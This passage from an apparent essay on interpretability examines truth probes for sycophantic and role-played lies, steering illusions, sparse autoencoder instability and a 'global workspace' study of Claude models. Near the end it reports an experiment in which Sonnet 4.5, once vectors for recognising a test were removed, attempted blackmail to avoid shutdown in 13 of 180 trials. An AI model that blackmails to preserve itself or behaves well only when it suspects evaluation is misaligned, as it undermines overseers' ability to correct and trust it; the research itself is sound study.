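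The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of about 0.55. For the first kind, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as a lie.

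The first label is open to doubt. The opinion of a user with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematical question, so a model that switches its answer to agree may have come to believe the new answer. A probe that detects no lie would then be right. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on these cases, and it could distinguish switched answers from unswitched ones, but it may be detecting deference to the user rather than insincerity.

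With the second label, a probe that had learned to detect plain truth would rank ordinary statements backwards. The probe trained on these pretended lies partly did this, scoring only 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

Uniformity can also change during training. In Llama models that had not yet been further trained as chat assistants, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers. After that training, the scores were 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in a smaller one.

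#### Comparing directions

Azizian and colleagues treat low cosine similarity as evidence that two probes detect different things, but Ying and colleagues argue that this measure can mislead. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the two units vary independently, and activations have a variance of 1 on the first and only 0.001 on the second, then the second unit hardly affects either probe's result. The two probes therefore sort statements in nearly the same way.

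Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records these variances and how the dimensions vary together, the similarity of directions **u** and **w** is

**u**ᵀΣ**w** / √(**u**ᵀΣ**u** × **w**ᵀΣ**w**)

For the two directions above, this is (1 − 0.025)/(1 + 0.025), or 0.95. Across pairs of datasets, the measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' results on the test data, and a probe whose results closely match those of a successful probe will also be successful. The measure corrects a mistake about geometry, but it doesn't explain why a model marks truth in similar ways in some subjects and not in others.

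#### One direction or several added together

Despite the failures on lying, Ying and colleagues trained one probe that worked for every kind of statement, including both kinds of lies. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on a single subject had failed to find it. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), varied training data also helped in an earlier attempt, where using more than 40 datasets improved results on new tasks.

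Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training on varied data produced truth directions consistent across subjects, with especially good results for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some accounts, such as a minimal version of functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects.

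But a probe that works for every subject in its training data need not have found a single state. Suppose a network marks statements about cities on unit 1 and statements about numbers on unit 2:

| Statement | Activations | City probe (1, 0) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, about cities | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, about numbers | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
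| False, about numbers | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The joint probe uses one direction and one decoding scheme for both subjects, but the network has two separate states. Similarly, a single measurement of a rat's thirst could be the sum of two conditions in the rat.

Azizian and colleagues found something like this in their data. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven probes, each trained on one dataset. If a third subject had its own unit, the joint probe in the table would give 0 for all its statements, so testing on a subject left out of training can show that a probe is merely a sum. Ying and colleagues' five ordinary kinds of truth pass a test of this sort, since a probe trained on one kind works on the others. Their evidence that the two kinds of lying share a direction is weaker, because it depends on joint training.

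Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that work for only one kind of truth. They trained a probe on all kinds together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed the most general directions. New probes trained on a single kind of statement still did well on that kind but fell towards chance on the others. The model therefore contains both general and specific information about truth, but we still have to find out which of the two it uses.

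### Changing activations to test use

To *steer* a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. In the toy network for negation, "Paris is in Spain" has activations of (−1, −1). Adding (2, 0) turns them into (1, −1), the activations for "Paris is not in Spain". If the network uses unit 1 to classify statements as true or false, it should now classify "Paris is in Spain" as true.

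Marks and Tegmark asked language models whether statements were true or false, changed the models' activations along the truth direction, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" before and after. The change could make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

This experiment tests only one use of a belief, answering a question about truth. A belief that umbrellas keep people dry should also affect what the model advises someone to take out in the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that such effects are hard to predict, because they depend on what else the model is doing. For example, the same true belief can help both an honest speaker and a liar, but lead them to say different things. Grammar is easier to test. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

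*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general method as listing the functions people ordinarily attribute to belief and checking whether a candidate state performs them. This method applies Lewis's search for whatever fills a causal role to a model's activations.

One such function is to support other beliefs. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis. When they moved the premise's representation along the truth direction, the hypothesis's representation also moved along it, which suggests that the direction helps models draw inferences from one sentence to the next. But the probes' results also often changed in response to preceding sentences that should have made no difference.

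Another function is to resist weak challenges. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to sort statements into those a model believes, disbelieves or is undecided about. To define a belief's stability, they considered the other statements that the model believes or is undecided about. Stability is the share of these statements that leave the belief intact when the model takes them as given. In a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

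The researchers then argued with the models. Among beliefs that the probes rated equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. So the readings help predict behaviour, but this is still a correlation, and the models might be using some other state that varies with what the probes read.

A direction may be readable but unused, as in the toy network for tense, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends a stricter test that combines reading and steering. When Ying and colleagues steered an actual model along directions specific to one subject, it became more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. For a model to have a single belief-like state, the same direction would have to pass both tests, and in this model the general direction was readable everywhere but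 failed the steering test.

### Hacking's electrons

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking based his realism on intervention. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes an experiment to find free quarks by measuring the electric charge on a small ball of niobium. When Hacking asked how the experimenters changed the charge, a friend told him they sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

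His full criterion is stricter than this remark. He thought people could experiment on something without believing it exists, but that using it as a tool to investigate something else should convince them. One of his examples is PEGGY II, a device that produced electrons with a chosen direction of spin. Physicists fired these electrons at a target to find out whether one of the fundamental forces is symmetric between left and right. They could design the device only because they already understood how electrons behave.

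Activations meet this standard, since researchers change them all the time, and nobody doubts that they exist. A truth state is harder to establish. When Marks and Tegmark change a model's verdict by steering it, they are still experimenting on the direction. To use the direction as a tool, a researcher might push the activations for "this patient has kidney disease" towards false to find out whether the model's advice on screening depends on the diagnosis or only on the patient's age. If such experiments reliably answered many questions, the truth direction would have something like the standing of the electrons in PEGGY II.

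### A route the model does not normally take

Steering can produce the right effect in the wrong way. Consider a network with three units that answers "true" if its output is positive. The output is twice the activation of unit 2 plus the activation of unit 3. A researcher has found a direction that adds up units 1 and 2:

| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
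| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False, after steering | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is always right about ordinary statements. Adding 1 to the two units it reads, units 1 and 2, changes its reading for a false statement from −1 to 1 and also changes the network's output. The direction therefore passes both tests. But for ordinary statements the output depends on unit 3, which steering leaves at −1. The probe is accurate because unit 1 varies with truth, although unit 1 affects nothing. Steering changes the output through unit 2, which stays at 0 for every ordinary statement and so plays no part in the network's normal processing.

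Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023 and found cases of it in language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition also covers some good explanations, and that the cases were artifacts of how Makelov and his colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about those cases, the toy network shows that successful reading and steering do not guarantee that a state has its usual effects.

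Deleting the direction can also mislead us. If we remove it from the activations for a true statement, they become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0. The network no longer classifies the statement, even though it never relied on the direction. A better check is whether steering produces activations that occur with ordinary statements. Here it doesn't, because no ordinary statement sets unit 2 to 1. We can also change the units one at a time. Changing unit 1 alone has no effect, while setting unit 3 alone to 1 reverses the verdict.

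### What a failure of uniformity shows

A probe trained on cities might fail on numbers for four reasons. The network may have a common mark of truth that the probe confused with something peculiar to cities, as the probes for affirmative sentences did. It may have a common mark whose sign depends on the subject. It may have two separate marks, each of which guides the model's output about its own subject. Or it may have no mark for numbers, and produce answers about them without any state that separates true from false. Only the last possibility is a reason to deny that the model has beliefs, and it applies only to beliefs about numbers.

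Herrmann and Levinstein accept part of this, allowing that a model which tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. But they also say that attributing beliefs to a model would not be helpful if none of its states meets their criteria. This doesn't follow if uniformity is the only criterion that fails. An engineer who runs a medical chatbot might learn a great deal from a truth direction that works only for medicine. And if brain scans showed that people judge claims about numbers and street directions by different neural marks, we would still say they believe that seven is larger than two and that the station is on the left.

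A better argument for some kind of uniformity does not depend on what is convenient for us. Evans held that a belief can serve many projects in combination with other beliefs. Someone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six and that it is now a quarter to seven can conclude that it is closed. A network could not use its marks for shops and for numbers to reach such conclusions if those marks never influenced the same later steps. We might then reasonably say that it had a detector for each subject instead of beliefs. But this argument requires only that the marks play the same role, so they can lie along different directions if they affect the rest of the network in the same way.

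Steering could test whether the two marks share a role. A researcher could give a model the statement "Paris is in France and seven is larger than two" and push only the mark for cities towards false, no further than an ordinary false statement would move it. She could then do the same with only the mark for numbers. If the marks share a role, either change should make the model reject the whole statement and any conclusion that depends on both halves.

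## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers who look for a truth direction choose a property first and then search for a direction that goes with it. With a *sparse autoencoder*, training first finds thousands of directions in a network's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each one stands for. If these directions are the network's own parts, a long enough list of them would cover everything the network represents, including things nobody had thought to look for.

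Many of a network's units respond to several unrelated things, so a list of units would be a poor list of what the network represents. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction spread over many units. The directions then interfere with one another, but not badly if only a few of the properties are present at once.

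### Rewriting an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a vector of length 1. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates a coefficient for every entry, and most of these coefficients are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results. With slightly different symbols, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

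**z** = *σ*(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂

where **h** is the activation vector, **z** is the list of coefficients and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. The columns of *W*₂ are the dictionary entries, and *σ* sets negative or small coefficients to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the biases **b** to make this loss as small as possible:

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + *αR*(**z**)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by *α*, is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary, often the sum of the coefficients.

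Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has entries (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. A French contract produces the activations (3, 4), which can be reconstructed exactly as either 3 × legal + 4 × French or 5 × French legal. If *α* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first version and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single entry.

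A *TopK* autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients. If *k* is 1 and the encoder multiplies the activations by each entry, the French contract gets coefficients of 3, 4 and 5, and the autoencoder keeps only the 5. An English contract with a French phrase in it might produce the activations (3, 1). Its coefficients are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the reconstruction is (3, 0), which omits the French phrase and has a squared error of 1.

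Real dictionaries have thousands to millions of entries, and researchers have trained them on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote the hope that such dictionaries could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Researchers could then check the list for safety, for instance to ensure that a model will never lie. This hope depends on a network having one correct list of features and on sparse autoencoders finding it.

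### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers set by a number called the *seed*. If the dictionary entries are the network's own parts, changing the seed should not change them. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the activations from one part of its sixth layer. Both received the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order.

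The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the entries were shared, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary of 131,000 entries trained on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

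They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were not obviously noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test of how well it predicts when the entry is active. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words, and their similarity was only 0.10.

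Agreement between runs was lower for dictionaries that were larger or used more entries at a time, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with a penalty on the coefficients than for the newer TopK kind, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and the older design, found over 90% of entries shared between runs on GPT-2.

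### Stable entries and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an entry with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

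Most entries fell into one of two groups, which the average does not show. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller number recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry *stable* if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it recurs in at most 5%. Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable entries but only 11% of stable ones. Stable entries more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

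To find out which entries matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on what was left. They removed four unstable entries for every stable one to offset the difference in how often they are active. Even so, removing unstable entries did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing stable ones.

Unstable entries may still span a space that recurs across runs. Suppose one run finds the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest similarity between an entry of the first run and one of the second is 2/3, just below the threshold, so no entry recurs. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, only with different axes, and both reconstruct (3, 3, 3) by taking 3 of each entry.

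Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same part of activation space. That part has an effective size of around 60% of the available dimensions, so we should expect some overlap by chance. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one run recognised them about equally well in another. Something about GPT-2's activations makes the same regions hard to divide up in a unique way.

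### How entries split and absorb one another

The dictionary's size affects which entries it contains. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier findings that a larger dictionary may replace one entry with several more specific ones, and that a second autoencoder can break entries down into others. The French contract shows why. Suppose a network handles language and subject separately, with ten of each. A dictionary with 20 entries can describe each text with two of them, one for the language and one for the subject. A dictionary with 100 entries can give every combination its own entry and use only one at a time, which lowers the penalty. The larger dictionary then describes a network like Lena, with her 100 separate sentences, although the network is like Paul.

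In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation vector in the training data. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single entry, but it would only be a list of the data. A lower loss therefore does not always mean that the dictionary is closer to the network's own parts.

Entries can also absorb one another. Suppose an activation of (1, 0) means a word starts with L, and the word "lion" adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). Two separate entries reconstruct this with coefficients that add up to 2, while a single entry along (0.71, 0.71) needs a coefficient of only 1.41. Training therefore favours an entry for "lion" that includes its first letter. The entry for words that start with L is then active for "lamp" and "letter" but not for "lion".

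The first unit is 1 for "lion" as well, so a simple probe would read the first letter correctly in every case, though someone who saw only this entry might conclude that the network makes an exception of lions. The lack of uniformity is in the dictionary, not the network. An engineer who monitors an entry for deceptive text could therefore miss a kind of deception that has its own entry. However, absorption does not seem to be the main reason seeds disagree. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their autoencoders, though they warn that the available test was not designed for that part of the network.

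### Networks with random weights

Researchers often take it as a good sign if they can say what an entry responds to. But according to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders also produce entries with plausible automatic descriptions when trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A sparse autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe even in a network with random weights. The word "lion" enters such a network as the same numbers every time, so it produces similar activations in different sentences, and the autoencoder can give "lion" an entry based on them. The entry is easy to describe because the word recurs in the text and the random network preserves this repetition. A clear description is therefore not enough to show that training gave a network the feature. To show that, researchers need to find that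 the entry does something in the trained network that its counterpart in the random network does not.

### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism about features with Putnam's argument from the success of science. They compare a trained network to a theory, since both condense data and predict new cases, and argue that the network's success would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They conclude that we have reason to believe the network contains real representations and an *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of how its learned internal structure produces its outputs.

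The second use concerns researchers' explanation of the network. Suppose this explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that these activations are representations. It would then be miraculous if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique and that we should be realists about features, by which they mean the variables of the network's computation. They do not claim that these variables are the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

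The results on seeds give good reason for this caution. If a dictionary's success were strong evidence that each of its entries is real, a second dictionary's success would be strong evidence for its entries too, even though most of them are different. A realist might reply that there is one long list of real features and each run finds only some of them. This is plausible because some of the unshared entries are easy to describe.

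We can test a simple version of this reply. In Paulo and Belrose's first comparison, 58% of the entries were missing from the other dictionary. If every feature were equally easy to find, the chance of an entry being missing from all eight other dictionaries would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The actual figure was about 35%. So if there is a single list, some of its features must be far easier to find than others. The two groups reported by Gerasimov and colleagues are consistent with this, but also with the idea that some regions of activation space have no correct list.

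A more modest realist can apply the argument only to whatever produced the success. Defenders of scientific realism often do this with past theories, many of which made good predictions despite being partly wrong. In GPT-2, the stable entries accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction, so the argument supports them best. For the unstable entries, it supports at most the region they share. The argument also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since even a tiny network for XOR had thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests.

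In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi list being hard to vary among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if we can't change its details without spoiling it. A dictionary whose unstable entries could equally well have been different is, to that extent, easy to vary, and so a worse explanation by their own standards.

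### The strong feature hypothesis

According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, a network computes only with directions that each represent one intelligible property. A complete list of these features would then fully describe the network. A weaker hypothesis, that networks represent some properties along directions, has much better support, including from steering experiments. But finding many such directions does not show that the network contains nothing else.

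Some variables may have a clear function without representing anything in the text. For example, a network that repeats a step several times might count the repetitions. Researchers who looked only at which texts activate this counter would find no pattern, but they could understand the counter if they knew the procedure it belongs to.

A network may also act on something it doesn't represent. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program whose designer says that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This usefully describes how the program plays, but the program stores no such rule. The tendency results from many other rules together. Dennett's broader worry was a regress. If a system could follow a rule only by representing it, it would need another rule for applying that representation, and so on. At some point, the system must simply work in a certain way, and no feature in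 an autoencoder's dictionary need correspond to that.

Other features may need more than one direction. The circles in networks that add hours on a dial are an example, and Engels and colleagues found similar circles for the days of the week in language models. Each day is a position on the circle, and no pair of axes is the correct one for describing it. Two autoencoders may therefore divide the same circle differently, which would explain some of the disagreement between seeds.

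Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Its entries are like the grid lines on a map. Two surveyors who draw their grids at different angles give every house different coordinates but agree about where the houses are. This comparison suits the unstable entries well but the stable ones less well, because surveyors free to choose any angle would not keep choosing the same one without a reason.

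### What agreement between runs would show

Such agreement might come from the network or from the method. The runs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared had the same design, data and loss. If the loss favours a separate entry for "lion", that entry will be stable across runs even if the network treats "lion" like any other word that starts with L.

Balagansky and colleagues used a public collection of autoencoders to match dictionary entries between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the collection's creators that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between layers was likely due to the shared seed.

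Several methods published in 2025 improve agreement, according to Gerasimov and colleagues' survey. Fel and colleagues tie the entries to typical examples in the data, and Wang and colleagues require the entries to have a fixed order of importance. Chen and colleagues group entries by how often they should be active, and Cho and colleagues train on text that the language model itself wrote. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder with the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable entries.

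These methods are useful for making results reproducible, but they provide weaker evidence for realism. If we used the same seed for every run, the runs would agree perfectly, and we would learn nothing about the network from their agreement. Adding constraints can have the same effect less obviously. The pooled dictionary contains stable entries because Gerasimov and colleagues selected them for stability.

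Even when runs disagree, there can be a correct list of features that none of them finds. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data from features they had chosen, some of which were confined to a small subspace. The autoencoders found the subspace but not the individual features in it. Two dictionaries can also work equally well without containing the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

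Random networks could help here as well. Suppose 75% of entries recur between runs on a trained network. If 70% also recur between runs on a random one, most of the agreement is probably due to the text and the method. If only 10% do, training must have given the network something that the runs detect. Agreement between different methods would be even stronger evidence. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin persuaded many sceptics that atoms exist by calculating the number of molecules in a given amount of substance from several unrelated phenomena, such as the motion of particles in water and the blue of the sky. His methods had little in common that could have led them all to the same wrong answer.

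### A workspace defined by its role

Another approach defines a representation by what it does, as Lewis defined pain, instead of by how well it helps to reconstruct activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from *global workspace theory*, according to which the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can read.

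Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model can put into words. For each token, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts. This gives one vector per token and layer, which they call a *J-lens vector* after the Jacobian, the matrix that records such effects. The *J-space* consists of all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients.

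The J-space is also a kind of sparse dictionary, but its entries don't depend on random starting weights. They do depend on the choice of prompts, though Gurnee and colleagues report that varying the number of prompts did not change their qualitative results. The definition includes an effect on the model's output, so changing a J-lens vector is expected to change the model's reports. As with pain and anxiety, the interesting effects are the ones outside the definition.

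#### Effects outside the definition

One such effect is on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

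They also tested uniformity within a system by checking whether many processes can read the same vector. If so, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The stronger swap may push activations outside their usual range, so the first figure is safer to rely on. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may be poor approximations of what it uses.

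Not everything goes through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
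| Say whether a sentence in another language interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The results for eight passages were similar. So the model has at least two states that carry information about the language, or two ways of using one state, and "the model represents the passage as Spanish" does not distinguish between them.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether representations of a concept outside the J-space would have these effects. They built vectors for unspoken concepts such as "spider" without using the J-lens, and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. A dictionary trained to reconstruct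 activations would mostly learn to reconstruct the other 85–90% of the variance.

One experiment comes close to Hacking's standard of using an entity as a tool to investigate something else. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 trials, it never attempted blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues then removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", to find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. The share of trials in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though evidently not the main one.

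#### What remains inference

These experiments measured the effects of particular vectors. The claim that the vectors belong to a single workspace is an inference, and Gurnee and colleagues say that their method captures the workspace only approximately. Each J-lens vector stands for one token, but many concepts take several words to express. At some layers, the sparse autoencoder dictionary entries most closely aligned with the J-space had a stronger effect on the next layer than the J-lens vectors did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these entries may be closer to the model's real workspace representations.

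The comparison with the brain is looser. In global workspace theory, separate processors compete to enter the workspace, which sends information back to them through loops. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors in the model, and information only moves forward within a single pass. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside author who set out to reproduce a small example on an open model also writes that the findings do not show whether Claude has such experience.

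Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, also examined the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Anthropic invited them to contribute their commentary, which appears in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This kind of scrutiny can improve experiments, but it is not an independent replication.

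The main experiments all used Claude models, which come from one company, so they are weak evidence of uniformity across systems. The J-lens would make a broader test fairly easy, because the vector for "spider" in one model has an obvious counterpart in any other model whose vocabulary includes the word. Autoencoder entries have no names, so researchers have to match them by similarity. With the J-lens, they could make the same swap in models from several companies and see whether the answers change in the same way, even if the vectors have nothing in common.
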